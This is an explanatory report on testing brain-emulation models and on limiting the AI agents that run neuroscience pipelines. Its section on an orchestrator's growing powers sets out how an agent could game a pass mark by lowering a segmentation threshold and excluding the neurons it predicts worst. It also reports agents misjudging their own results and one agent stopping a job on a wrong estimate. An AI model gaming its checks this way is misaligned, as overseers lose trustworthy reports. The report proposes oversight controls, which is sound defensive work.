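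Testing the model in a body shows whether small errors build up once its movements change what it senses. Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test" in 2023, which a virtual animal passes if nobody can distinguish its behaviour in new surroundings from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build dams. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the test as more of a concept than a finished benchmark. It also doesn't check how the behaviour is produced, so passing it would show only that the virtual animal is a good simulation.

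They recommend a suite of tests. They rated existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and no model scored highly on all ten. A lab that uses a suite should set a pass mark for each kind of evidence, because if it averaged the scores, a model with excellent forecasts could pass despite responding wrongly to perturbation.

### The debate over predictive brain models

The difference between predicting a brain's activity and reproducing its mechanism became more widely disputed in 2026, as several well-funded teams trained large networks on brain data. In March, Meta released TRIBE v2, which predicts human brain responses to video, sound and language. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) reports that its data came from over 1,000 hours of fMRI scans of 720 people. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls the model a "digital twin of human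 neural activity" that lets researchers test theories without human subjects. But TRIBE v2 is a simulation, however well it predicts the scans, because fMRI tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons and can't show what any single neuron does.

Neural foundation models can partly generalize across species, brain regions and tasks, according to The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work*, which also discusses whether people will be able to understand them. Two Brown University researchers expect the approach to transform neuroscience, but The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026) reports that scientists first need to understand better how the models work. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes a November debate in *The Journal of Neuroscience*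 between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity will also explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

Researchers at York University in Toronto have developed a test that emulation projects could use. The usual method checks whether a vision model's internal features can predict how neurons respond to a picture. The York team also checked whether the neurons' responses could predict the model's features. They used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images, plus 300 stylized images such as drawings and outlines. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* reports that the models predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the models' features poorly. Comparing one brain with another didn't produce this imbalance, so noisy recordings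 are unlikely to be the whole explanation. WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026) adds that the team warned neuroscientists that relying on such models could lead to misleading conclusions.

Every internal feature of an emulation should correspond to something in the animal. The usual test checks whether the model predicts recordings from the animal, and the reverse test checks whether the recordings predict the model's internal features. A fish model with a hidden "global brain state" that has no counterpart in the fish could pass the usual test and fail the reverse one. However, the reverse test needs recordings from most of the brain. If a lab has recorded only 1% of the neurons, a feature that the recordings don't predict may correspond to unrecorded neurons.

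### Five lines of independence

A test is independent if the builder, whether a person or an AI, can change the result only by improving the model. The five lines below are a proposed checklist, and a test can meet four of them and still fail the fifth.

| Line | How dependence creeps in | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The builder sees test recordings, or sees so many scores on them that it learns what they contain. | The score drops on a fresh recording. |
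| Test design | The builder picks the stimuli, behaviours or measure. | A trivial model scores just as well, or the ranking changes when an outsider picks the tasks. |
| Code | The tester uses the builder's programs to clean the data, run the model or compute the score. | A program that someone else writes from the same description gives a different score. |
| Model family | The AI that wrote the model, or a close relative, also writes the tests or judges the results. | Both miss the same faults when people plant some on purpose. |
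| Incentives | The people who judge the model need it to pass. | Failed tests go unreported, or the pass mark moves after the results come in. |

If a tester uses the builder's code, the score can be wrong even when the test data is secret, so this kind of dependence is easy to miss. Suppose the builder's cleaning program smooths each neuron's activity by averaging the current measurement with the two before it and the two after it. The last value the model receives is then partly computed from the next two measurements, which the model is supposed to predict. The program cleans the training and test recordings in the same way, so the model scores well on both. A tester who starts from the raw recording and smooths it using only past measurements would see the score drop.

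The incentives of builders and testers are hard to separate in a field of fewer than 500 people. Philip Shiu, for example, led the work on the 2024 fly brain model, co-wrote the 2025 report on the state of the field and works at Eon Systems, a company that builds emulations. This isn't improper, but a funder looking for a disinterested expert on fly models will have few to choose from. One remedy is to pay outsiders for each fault they find, so that at least some people gain when an emulation fails a test.

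### A second AI as a second opinion

A small team will be tempted to have another AI model check the first one's work. Engineers had a similar idea for critical software, where several teams would write the same program separately and the system would follow the majority result. They assumed the programs would rarely fail together.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked separately from one specification, and each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would imply if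 failures were independent. Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes because certain parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

Language models probably have more in common than those students did, since developers train them in similar ways on much of the same text. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. In the same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

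These studies mostly used exam-style questions and AI models that are now old, so their figures don't transfer to checking brain models. They do show that coming from different companies is weak evidence that two AIs make independent errors. Wrongly assuming independence can lead to a large underestimate of the faults that both miss. If two checkers each miss 5% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25% of faults. If the second also misses half of the faults the first misses, that figure rises to 2.5%.

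A lab can measure how much two checkers' misses overlap by planting faults. People could make 40 copies of a working model and plant a different fault in each, perhaps by reversing the sign of one cell type, deleting a bundle of connections or letting the model read its test data. If one checker misses 8 of the faults and the other misses 10, both should miss about 2 of the same faults if their misses are independent (40 × 0.2 × 0.25). If they both miss 7, the second checker has caught only one fault that the first missed. Its agreement then adds little, and the lab would do better with a different kind of check, such as a new experiment on an animal.

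### The cost of reusing test data

Even honest scoring becomes misleading when a lab scores many models on the same data and reports the best. Suppose a search produces k equally good models and scores each one on n independent trials. If the error varies between trials with a standard deviation of σ, a model's average score varies by luck with a standard deviation of s = σ/√n. The expected luck of the best-scoring model has an upper limit:

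1. Let X₁ to X_k be the amounts by which luck improves each model's score. They are roughly normal with a mean of zero. Let M be the largest of them.
2. For any positive number t, e^(tM) is one of the terms e^(tXᵢ), so it can't exceed their sum. Each term has an average of e^(t²s²/2), so the average of e^(tM) is at most k × e^(t²s²/2).
3. The exponential curve bends upwards, so e raised to t times the average of M can't exceed the average of e^(tM). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average of M is at most (ln k)/t + ts²/2.
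4. This limit is lowest when t = √(2 ln k)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln k), or σ√(2 ln k / n).

With 1,000 models and 100 trials, the limit is σ√(13.8/100), or about 0.37σ. If the models' chance errors are independent, the actual average is a little lower, about 0.32σ. Suppose every model has a true error of 0.8 and σ is 0.5. The winner will have a measured error of about 0.64, although it is no better than the rest.

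Models scored on the same trials share some of the same chance errors, which reduces the effect. A correlation of 0.75 between their scores halves it. Adding more models makes little difference, since even a million would raise the limit only to 0.53σ. The number of trials matters more, and a brain recording has fewer independent trials than it seems to. The test portion of the *ZAPBench* recording contains over a thousand moments, but neighbouring moments are so similar that together they contain only as much information as far fewer independent ones.

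The limit assumes that nobody uses the scores to design the next model. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed how misleading the scores can become when somebody does. They created 20,000 examples with random labels and 10,000 meaningless features, so that no program could do better than 50% on new examples. They used half of the examples for training and half for testing. An analyst then kept only features that seemed to predict the labels in both halves, and combined 500 of them. The resulting program scored about 63% on the test data.

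Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a small program between the builder and the test data:

1. The builder submits a model, and the program scores it on both the training data and the test data.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, which the program varies slightly at random, it returns the training score. The builder learns almost nothing about the test data.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the test score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
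4. When the budget runs out, the lab retires the test data.

In the example with random labels, this method correctly gave an accuracy of about 50%. An emulation lab could use it for ordinary recordings, but it would work badly for new kinds of stimulus or perturbation. In those cases, the two scores would differ because the experiments differ, so nearly every query would use up some of the budget. A hundred perturbation trials are also too few, since the noise needed to protect them would hide most real differences between models. The lab should keep those trials sealed, use them once, on a single final model, and then collect new ones.

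### The embodied fly from Eon Systems

In early March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate, next to a display of its brain activity. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He didn't say which behaviours this figure covered or how anyone had measured them. A second figure, 95%, can't measure how well the new fly moves, because it comes from 2024 work on a brain model that had no body. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross attributed it to that model in a post reprinted as Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, and Futurism also attributed it to the 2024 research.

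Two days after Andregg's announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the method but gave no accuracy figure. The system combines Shiu's brain model with a published model of the fly's body, and the two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model computes how this activity spreads. Software then reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and turns their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "groom". Controllers carry out these instructions, and Eon's post says they were trained to imitate real flies.

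According to the post, the company chose the links between brain and body somewhat arbitrarily by hand, and the visual activity is somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. The post also includes a warning not to treat the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

Eon's demonstration offered little new data for testing the emulation. The 2024 model had already simulated feeding and grooming without a body, and Eon didn't report any behaviour or recording that it had held back for testing. Eon has a stronger case for how it built the brain, because the connection strengths came from synapse counts and not from training the network to act like a fly.

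The test design was weaker because Eon chose an arena and a sequence of events in which there was usually one obvious thing to do. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Eon's model also lacks the nerve cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn a living fly's brain commands into leg movements. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body that can already walk can turn even noisy signals into steps, which hides the brain model's errors.

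This is also relevant to the choice of model family for an AI judge. Eon didn't use an AI judge, but viewers judged its simulated fly by its lifelike movement, which came from controllers trained to reproduce that kind of movement.

Outsiders could examine the published brain and body models, but not the code that joined them. Peer reviewers of *The digital sphinx*, a reply to Eon from Brunton's team, point out that the company's claims came without a paper, preprint or code. As a result, it is unclear even how Eon joined the models. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* says Eon used deep reinforcement learning, whereas Eon's post describes links chosen by hand and controllers trained by imitation.

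Eon was a start-up that needed attention and investment, but its critics have interests too. Carboncopies, for example, is a non-profit that promotes brain emulation and is developing its own way to evaluate models. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### What a worm's brain in a fly's body showed

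Brunton's team connected a network based on the worm's 302 neurons to a fly's body. After they used deep reinforcement learning to train a second network to translate between the two, the fly walked. No fly works this way, so lifelike walking is poor evidence for the brain model behind it. This result applies less directly to Eon's fly if Eon did choose the links between brain and body by hand, because the trained part in that fly was the body's controllers.

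The reviewers liked the warning but asked for more rigour. One wanted the team to test the preprint's claim that a randomly connected network would have done just as well. Another noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the trained network may have found and used a real rhythm in the worm's circuit. Walking may be an especially easy case, and a network with a worm's wiring might do much worse at navigating by sight. A third reviewer asked how the team could have recognized a useless model without knowing from the start that it was useless.

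A tester could run the same fly body with its real connectome, with the same number of connections shuffled at random, with a random network and with the three-rule script. If all four find the food and groom equally well, the task doesn't test the connectome. The tester should then look for results that only the real wiring predicts correctly, such as how a living fly behaves after researchers silence a particular neuron. Preserving Hope and Carboncopies both also suggest looking inside the emulated brain for the fly's compass, a patch of activity that tracks which way the animal is facing. The best evidence for Eon's fly comes from the 2024 model, which, before it had a body, made some successful predictions about which neurons respond to taste.

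### Synthetic brains with known answers

Nobody has a complete record of a real brain against which to check an emulation. The Carboncopies Foundation plans to avoid this problem in its Brain Emulation Challenge by using an artificial brain whose every connection and setting is known. Its software generates the brain, then produces the kind of data that a laboratory would collect from it. Entrants would reconstruct a working model from the data, and the organizers would compare it with the original. The challenge had not launched by December 2025, and the foundation's 2026 reply to Eon still described it as in development. The foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) says there is still no validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

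With this design, the organizers can generate a new brain for every round, so they never have to reuse one. The design also prevents the builders from choosing the test. Like the simulated zebrafish, it can show whether a method found the right mechanism or only predicted well, and at which step it went wrong.

The greatest risk is that the organizers' artificial brains and an entrant's method share code or a model family. If the organizers build their brains from simple spiking neurons and the method assumes simple spiking neurons, it starts with part of the answer, an advantage it won't have with real neurons. The organizers could reduce this risk by having several groups write generators with different equations and keeping some of them secret. They could also add features that no entrant expects, such as a slow chemical signal that travels outside the synapses. A method that can't detect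 when its assumptions are wrong shouldn't be used on real tissue.

A high score would still be evidence about the method, not about any animal. Failure is more informative, since a method that can't reconstruct a simplified brain from clean data is unlikely to reconstruct a real one. Carboncopies has an interest in its test becoming the standard, so it would help if another group did the scoring.

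### Independent verification in engineering

Other fields have had to decide who checks a system when its builders can't be trusted to judge it alone. NASA opened a separate centre for independent verification and validation of its software in 1993, after the Challenger inquiry and the National Research Council had recommended independent oversight. Its engineers distinguish three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the checkers did not help build the system and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means they choose what to examine and can report their findings without the project's permission. Financial independence means the project can't cut their budget.

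The first kind covers data, test design, code and model family, and the other two cover incentives. An emulation funder could copy the arrangement by setting aside part of the grant for testing before work starts and paying it to another laboratory, which would keep the sealed recordings and report to whoever signs the final result.

ASME V&V 40, a 2018 American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for computer models of medical devices, helps modellers decide how much testing is enough. It distinguishes verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that the equations describe the real thing. The modeller first states the question and what part the model will play in answering it. The amount of evidence required then depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

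A fly model used to choose which neurons to study next needs only modest evidence, because an experiment will soon expose a bad choice. A mouse model that replaces some animal tests of a drug needs much more. Under the standard, a lab therefore can't call a model "validated" in general. Eon's fly might be adequate for trying out ways to connect a brain to a body, one of the uses the company's technical post suggests.

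### Whether only an AI could check such a model

One objection is that people may be unable to check the model themselves. A fly has about 140,000 neurons and a human has about 86 billion, and an AI search may write equations that nobody understands. On this view, a project that doesn't trust AI to do the checking will never finish.

People can test an emulation's predictions without following every neuron. They choose an experiment, record what the model predicts, run the experiment on an animal and compare the result with the prediction. If they check 400 predictions picked at random, they can estimate the overall success rate to within about five percentage points, whether the brain is a worm's or a human's. A random sample can miss rare faults, so testers should sample each brain region and type of behaviour separately.

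AI can help most by looking for those rare faults. An agent could search for situations where the model is likely to fail and propose experiments to test them, with people approving any that involve an animal. This makes it a supervised agent (level 3). It doesn't need to be very trustworthy, because the experiment will show whether a fault it reports is real. There is no such check on a report that everything is fine, so the agent's approval shouldn't count towards a pass.

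The objection is more convincing for the model's code. People can't review a million-line program produced by a search, and it may contain shortcuts that random tests rarely trigger. Limiting the program's size and the inputs each neuron's rule can use reduces this problem, because testers then have to read only one short rule per cell type and a fixed program that connects the cells.

For a human emulation, the larger obstacle is missing data. Researchers have recorded almost none of a human brain's neurons, and they can't ethically perturb thousands of them one by one. A more capable AI would lack these measurements too. Researchers could ask the emulation about memories that its builders never saw and compare the answers with diaries or relatives' accounts, but this would test only behaviour.

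## Agents that run several stages at once

Each stage described so far has its own tools and limits, but something also has to start the stages, pass results between them and decide what to do when one fails. A fixed script (level 1) can do nearly all of this. An agent can help work out why a stage failed, but if it controls the whole pipeline, it can also change an early stage to raise the final score.

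### Two kinds of orchestrator

A workflow script lists the stages in order, along with each stage's input file, its output file and the check the output must pass. After segmentation, for example, the script might check that the output covers the whole image volume before it starts proofreading. If the check still fails after a set number of retries, the script stops and alerts someone. fMRIPrep, a widely used program for preparing human brain scans, is a fixed workflow of roughly this kind.

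An orchestrator agent gets a goal and the results so far, and picks the next step itself. It can fix a fault that nobody planned for, such as a file in an unexpected format, and start other work while a slow job runs. It can also use results from a later stage to change an earlier one. If fitting the model doesn't determine the strength of some connections, the agent can ask for the neurons they link to be perturbed in the next recording.

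An agent that runs several stages must be able to take all the actions those stages require, and this combination can be more dangerous than the actions of any single stage. For example, the testing program can read the held-out recordings, and the fitting program can change the model. An agent that can do both can fit the model to the recordings meant to test it.

### A fly pipeline with seven stages

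Horstmann and colleagues, at Cornell University and the Janelia Research Campus, tested whether agents could build a neuroscience pipeline, first one stage at a time and then as a whole. The pipeline analyzes fly behavior and doesn't emulate anything. It starts with videos of flies from ten genetic lines, in which experimenters used light to perturb particular neurons. It ends with a statistical test of whether the perturbation changed how long the flies' feet stayed on the ground.

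The researchers tested four agents by running two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each in its maker's coding program (Claude Code or Codex) and in another called Terminus-2. Each agent had three attempts at every stage. The agents wrote their code using a small sample, usually three of 44 videos, and the researchers then ran the code on the full set.

To pass, an agent's code had to be about as good as the scientists' own. Body tracking had to match an established tracking program. The average error in locating body parts could be up to 1.5 times that of the scientists' software, and the walking classifier needed at least 95% of the existing classifier's accuracy. Where the researchers scored each video separately, 95% of the videos had to pass. In the last stage, the agent had to reach the right conclusion for all ten lines at three levels of statistical significance. Doubling the tolerances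 would have left 92% of the verdicts unchanged.

Only Claude Code and Codex attempted the whole pipeline. Each tried three times with instructions for every stage and three times with only the raw data and the final goal. The last column of the table covers the six attempts with full instructions.

| Stage | Alone, all four agents (of 12) | Alone, Claude Code and Codex (of 6) | Within the whole pipeline (of 6) |
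|---|---|---|---|
| Follow each fly's body | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Convert positions to a common scale | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Locate 21 points on each body | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Calculate speeds and other features | 10 | 6 | 1, given correct body tracking |
| Detect walking | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Divide each leg's steps into phases | 2 | 0 | 0, given correct body tracking |
| Compare the ten lines | 8 | 4 | 0 |

All 12 runs of the whole pipeline failed the final comparison. On average, the agents reached the right conclusion for between 2.3 and 4.7 of the ten lines, depending on the agent and the instructions. They found only one of the 48 significant effects across the 12 runs. That total implies four lines with an effect in each run, so a program that reported no effect for every line would have got six right.

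No agent could track the flies' bodies, but the final stage failed mostly because of errors in the stages between tracking and the final comparison. When the researchers put correct body tracking into the six runs with full instructions, the final stage still failed every time. When they replaced the results of all the earlier stages with correct ones, it passed in three of the six. Claude Code's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.93 and Codex's from 0.30 to 0.83.

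The agents also did worse work when they had more to do. Pass rates fell even on the scaling, body-point and walking stages, which the researchers scored independently of earlier results. Nearly half of the body-point and walking models from these runs broke the required file format, a mistake the agents didn't make when they built one stage at a time. The agents used simpler methods too. Codex spent only one hour on the whole pipeline, while its average times for the seven separate stages add up to 2.4 hours.

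### Set scores and self-judgement

The agents improved their work steadily when they had a score to aim for. In the body-point stage, they had labelled images and a target error, and in all 11 attempts that went through several versions, the last version was better than the first. In nine of these, the agent submitted its best version. Results were poor with earlier instructions that left out the target. After the researchers added it, the agents began checking their work against it.

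For body tracking, the agents had only raw video and had to judge for themselves whether their program was following the flies. In six of the eight attempts where the agent wrote several versions of its program, it submitted one that was worse than its best. In four of the eight, it submitted one that was worse than its first. Looking at images seldom helped. One agent viewed an image of a fly that a bug in its own code had left crooked, judged the alignment acceptable, and then trained a model on such images.

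An orchestrator constantly has to judge whether a result is good enough to pass to the next stage, which is what these agents did worst. People should therefore define what counts as good enough for each hand-off, in writing, before the run begins. The study covers a single pipeline, and newer models may judge their own work better. But a written standard would still be useful then, because people could check whether the model met it.

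### Different pipelines from the same scans

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Virtual Neuroscientist*, describe NEXUS, a system in which a supervising agent directs four others that inspect the data, process it, check its quality and train a model. They tested it on predicting from human brain scans who had ADHD in one dataset and who had Alzheimer's disease in another. NEXUS ran as an open-ended agent (level 4), with no person approving its steps.

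Each dataset had 160 people for developing the method and 40 for the final test. NEXUS completed all five runs on each. Its average accuracy was 65.4% for ADHD, compared with 57.0% for the best fixed workflow, and 84.5% for Alzheimer's, compared with 83.0%. NEXUS therefore classified three or four more people correctly for ADHD, and less than one more for Alzheimer's, on average.

NEXUS used different methods on different runs. For the ADHD scans, it delivered a pipeline based on the software package fMRIPrep in three runs and one based on another package, AFNI, in the other two. It kept between 126 and 135 of the 160 people. For the Alzheimer's scans, it used one package in three runs and a mixture of two in the others, and kept between 140 and 154 people. This variation does little harm if the only aim is predicting a diagnosis. But if an emulation project's orchestrator chose a different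 segmentation program and different exclusions on every run, the project would have several maps of the same brain and no obvious way to choose between them.

People still did much of the work that made this possible. They set the goal, limited NEXUS to three candidate pipelines, withheld the test scans from it and packaged specialist software into ready-made functions. In smaller trials on 20 people's scans, NEXUS finished all ten runs with these functions but only two of ten without them. Three people rated samples of the images to check NEXUS's quality control, but they often disagreed. For one type of image, one rater passed 71% of the 160 samples and another passed 98%.

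### What retries add

*NS-Copilot* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for analyzing recordings of brain activity. Its agents choose among nine pretrained models, write the analysis code and report the result. If no model reaches a target score, a controller agent reads the results and either changes part of the code or requests a new plan. People supplied the data, the task and a description of each model, and restricted the code to an isolated environment.

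NS-Copilot ran eight times on each of three tasks. On the main measure, it scored 57.2% at distinguishing Alzheimer's disease, another dementia and good health, compared with 51.0% for the best competing system. For Parkinson's disease, it scored 71.3%, compared with 65.5%. It barely led at predicting from a mouse's neural activity which way the mouse would lick, with 74.4% compared with 74.0%.

The retries themselves did little to improve scores. In 48 runs on the Alzheimer's data, two forced rounds of changes improved 20 results, worsened 20 and lowered the average by 0.1 points. The reported gain was still 3.8 points because the system kept the best of the three rounds. Luck alone could produce such a gain. If three rounds are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the best of them will on average be 3.8 points above the first.

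To avoid this bias, Liu and colleagues ran a separate test with one pretrained model fixed in advance, no retries and data that no part of the run had used. The pretrained model still raised the score by 13.3 points on the Alzheimer's task and 6.8 on the mouse task, but by only 0.7 on Parkinson's. Without pretrained models, the system's first attempt scored slightly below a single coding agent on the two tasks where they compared them. The gain came from giving the agents better tools, which a fixed script could also use.

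### Agents that audit other agents

*BrainPilot* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which a lead agent assigns work to specialist agents in literature, experimental design, coding and writing. An auditor agent then compares the numbers, files and citations in the draft report with the evidence in the project's folder. A researcher sets the goal and can inspect each step, but the agents keep working in the meantime.

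Its results were mixed, and nearly all came from single runs. One task required tracking neurons across a worm's brain. With access to its library of neuroscience knowledge, the system scored 0.09 out of 1 on this task when it used one language model, and produced nothing that could be graded when it used the other three. No competing system scored above 0.18. The library didn't reliably help on the developers' own four tasks either. In 26 comparisons across all the systems tested, it raised eight scores, lowered 14 and left four unchanged.

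The auditor can catch an invented number, but it can't catch a wrong number if an earlier agent saved the same number in a file. BrainPilot's permanent record has a similar weakness because its entries are the agents' own reports of what they did, even though agents can't edit them later. An emulation project should have a fixed program log every file, setting and command directly, and treat the agent's account as commentary.

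### How errors build up

Suppose each of seven stages works 95% of the time and their failures are independent. The chance that all seven work is 0.95^7, or about 70%. For the whole pipeline to work 95% of the time, each stage would have to work about 99.3% of the time.

If failures aren't independent, the figure can be anywhere from 65% to 95%. It is 65% if no two stages fail in the same run, because their 5% failure rates then add up to 35%, and 95% if all seven fail in the same 5% of runs. Shared mistakes can therefore make more runs succeed, but they also make the failures harder to notice.

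For example, suppose that 30% of runs go wrong and a final check catches 80% of those. About 8% of the results that pass will be wrong. If the checker uses the same model as the earlier stages and tends to miss the same errors, it might catch only 40%, and about 20% of the results that pass will be wrong.

Hand-offs between stages can also fail. If each of the six hand-offs between seven stages is right 98% of the time, the chance of complete success falls from 70% to about 62%. People can easily miss these errors because no stage has failed. In the ADHD run that Han and colleagues describe step by step, quality control passed 134 people's scans, failed 24 and left two unrated. The next agent processed all 136 people whose scans hadn't failed, and the summary table appears to count them all as having passed.

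A time limit can also distort a hand-off. NS-Copilot recorded a score of zero whenever a program ran for more than five minutes. One large model averaged 21% on the Alzheimer's task and ranked last, but scored 62% and ranked first when the researchers gave it more time. An orchestrator that received only the scores would have discarded the best model because of the time limit.

Stage pass rates may also fall when one agent runs all the stages. In six separate attempts at each stage of the fly pipeline, Claude Code and Codex between them passed scaling five times, body-point six times and walking five times. If those rates had held and failures were independent, about four of the six full-instruction runs would have passed all three stages, but none did. Six runs are too few for a precise estimate, but multiplying the success rates of separate stages was clearly too optimistic here.

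Small errors also accumulate when an agent repeatedly edits the same file. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Philippe Laban, Tobias Schnabel and Jennifer Neville had 19 language models make long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields. By the end, even the best models had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average, and access to tools didn't help. The loss at each edit can be small, since a document that keeps 98.6% of its content each time has about 75% left after 20 edits.

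An emulation project has many files of this kind, such as the list of excluded neurons and the table that matches cells in the wiring map to cells in the recording. As with proofreading edits, an agent should only propose changes to these files. The fixed program that applies each change should confirm that no other line has changed.

### How an orchestrator's powers grow

An orchestrator can end up controlling a project's scientific standards without anyone deciding to allow it. A lab might start with an agent that can only launch jobs.

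1. A segmentation job crashes overnight, so the lab lets the agent restart failed jobs.
2. Some jobs crash again because they run out of memory. The lab lets the agent edit the settings file, which also contains the threshold for joining two pieces of neuron.
3. The fitted model misses its pass mark. The agent treats this as another failed job, lowers the threshold and runs the segmentation again. The new map has more connections, which gives the model more ways to match the recording, and the score improves.
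4. The score is still too low, so the agent tightens the quality rule for recordings and excludes the neurons that the model predicts worst.

The last step can turn a failure into a pass without improving the model. Suppose the model passes if its average error is below 0.6. If 900 neurons have an average error of 0.5 and another 100 have an average error of 2, the overall average is 0.65 and the model fails. Excluding the 100 lowers the average to 0.5, so the model passes. The only change in the log is a stricter quality rule, which looks like good practice.

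Published systems already have some of these powers. NS-Copilot's controller can replace the features and the whole analysis plan after a low score. In the ADHD example, NEXUS's supervisor tried other ways of processing the scans after seeing the first model's results, and considered the model's performance when it chose the final pipeline. This was reasonable because the researchers had asked for the best prediction and kept the test data hidden, but in an emulation project, a better prediction wouldn't be enough to justify changing the map.

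### Limits on the orchestrator

These limits are a proposal and don't come from any of the systems above.

A script should run the pipeline by default. If a job crashes, the script may restart it with the same settings, at most twice. If an output fails its scientific check, the script should stop. A supervised agent can then read the logs, test possible repairs on a copy and propose one, and a person decides whether to use it. The agent may instead propose that the check is wrong. In the fly study, some of the agents' failures came from errors in the scientists' reference solutions. If people agree that the check is wrong, they should correct it and rescore every earlier result.

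Each stage should run under its own account, with access only to the files and instruments it needs. The orchestrator should have none of the passwords to these accounts and should only be able to send a request to a fixed program to start an approved stage. It also shouldn't be able to stop an instrument, except through the same emergency procedure that people use. One agent in the fly study shut down a training job 11 minutes after it started because the agent had wrongly put the running time at 7.6 hours. That job only had to be restarted, but the same mistake during cutting could ruin a brain.

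Data should flow in one direction. Once a stage's output passes its check, the script freezes it, and later stages can read it but not change it. Like proofreading tools, the programs that clean recordings or decide what to exclude should not have access to model scores. This gives up some of the feedback that makes an agent attractive, but the lab can keep the most useful part. The fitting stage may suggest what to record from the next animal, since that produces new evidence. If it points to a possible error in existing data, someone who hasn't seen how the correction would affect the score should check the images or recordings.

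The orchestrator should have no write access to objectives, pass marks, test data or scoring programs, and no read access to the test data. BrainPilot's benchmark had similar restrictions. It ran each submitted program without a network connection, let it write only to a folder for its predictions, and opened the held-out labels after the program had finished.

The main objection is that a script can't adapt to messy data. One of NEXUS's candidate pipelines failed on all ten sample scans, and the agents noticed and switched to another. A script with the same check would have stopped and waited for a person. NEXUS's ADHD runs took 54 hours on average, so waiting a few hours would have been a modest delay. But a project with thousands of unusual faults could lose months.

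Such a project could let an agent build and repair the pipeline on practice data, where it can retry freely. NEXUS's final product was a fixed set of processing steps that could run on new scans. An emulation lab could have an agent produce several pipelines, compare them on hand-traced tissue that the agent never saw, and lock the best one before running it on the recorded brain.

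## Checkpoints and human approval

A pipeline script can stop when an output fails its check, but a person should also approve some steps before the work continues. People review each request less carefully the more often they have to sign off. A project should therefore require human approval only for irreversible steps and changes to an objective, and use automatic checkpoints everywhere else.

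### A check for each hand-off

The table applies this rule to a project that records, maps and models one zebrafish larva. The table is a proposal, and a real project would have to set its own pass marks.

| Hand-off | Frozen beforehand | Measurement | Pass mark | Who signs | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to live recording | perturbation menu, light caps, session length | harm to practice larvae under the same plan | 29 unharmed in a row | the person responsible for the animals | the session doesn't start |
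| Recording to killing and fixation | two copies of the raw recording, with the test part sealed | share of neurons recorded; whether the copies match | the share set before the session | the recording lead and the holder of the test data | a deputy in the room decides; without one, the fish goes back to its tank |
| Fixed tissue to cutting | the cutting protocol | sections lost from practice blocks | never two in a row | the microscopy lead | the block stays in storage |
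| Sections to images | raw images | random tiles, scanned again slowly | no failures in 3,000 tiles per region | nobody | the script rescans any region that fails |
| Images to aligned volume | the aligned volume | misaligned area and lost natural shape in random squares | limits from a traced test block | nobody | work stops after a failure |
| Edits to wiring map | each batch of edits | random edits, plus every join between large segments | error rate below the limit for that type of edit | nobody; proofreaders judge the edits | the batch stays out of the map |
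| Wiring map to fitting | a numbered version of the map | errors along hand-traced neurons | limit from a trial fit | nobody | fitting continues on the previous version |
| Fitted model to final test | one model, its code and all pass marks | validation errors; influence between unconnected neurons | better than the naive rules; no such influence | the holder of the test data, at another laboratory | the test data stay sealed |
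| Test results to public claim | all results, including failures | each kind of test separately | every mark set before the test | the outside tester | the lab makes no claim |
| Storage to deletion | the compressed copy | tracing and synapse detail in samples | no worse than with the raw images | a named archivist | the lab keeps everything |

Six of the ten hand-offs need a person's signature. Making a public claim is one of them, because a claim is hard to withdraw. Deleting images is another, so a fish project that keeps all its images would need only five signatures in several years of work.

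A lack of response never counts as approval. Waiting is usually safe because a stained tissue block or a sealed recording can be stored, but approval for fixation is more urgent. A six-day-old larva's brain changes from day to day, so the longer the lab waits after recording, the less well the recording matches the wiring. Someone with the authority to approve fixation should be in the building before the recording starts.

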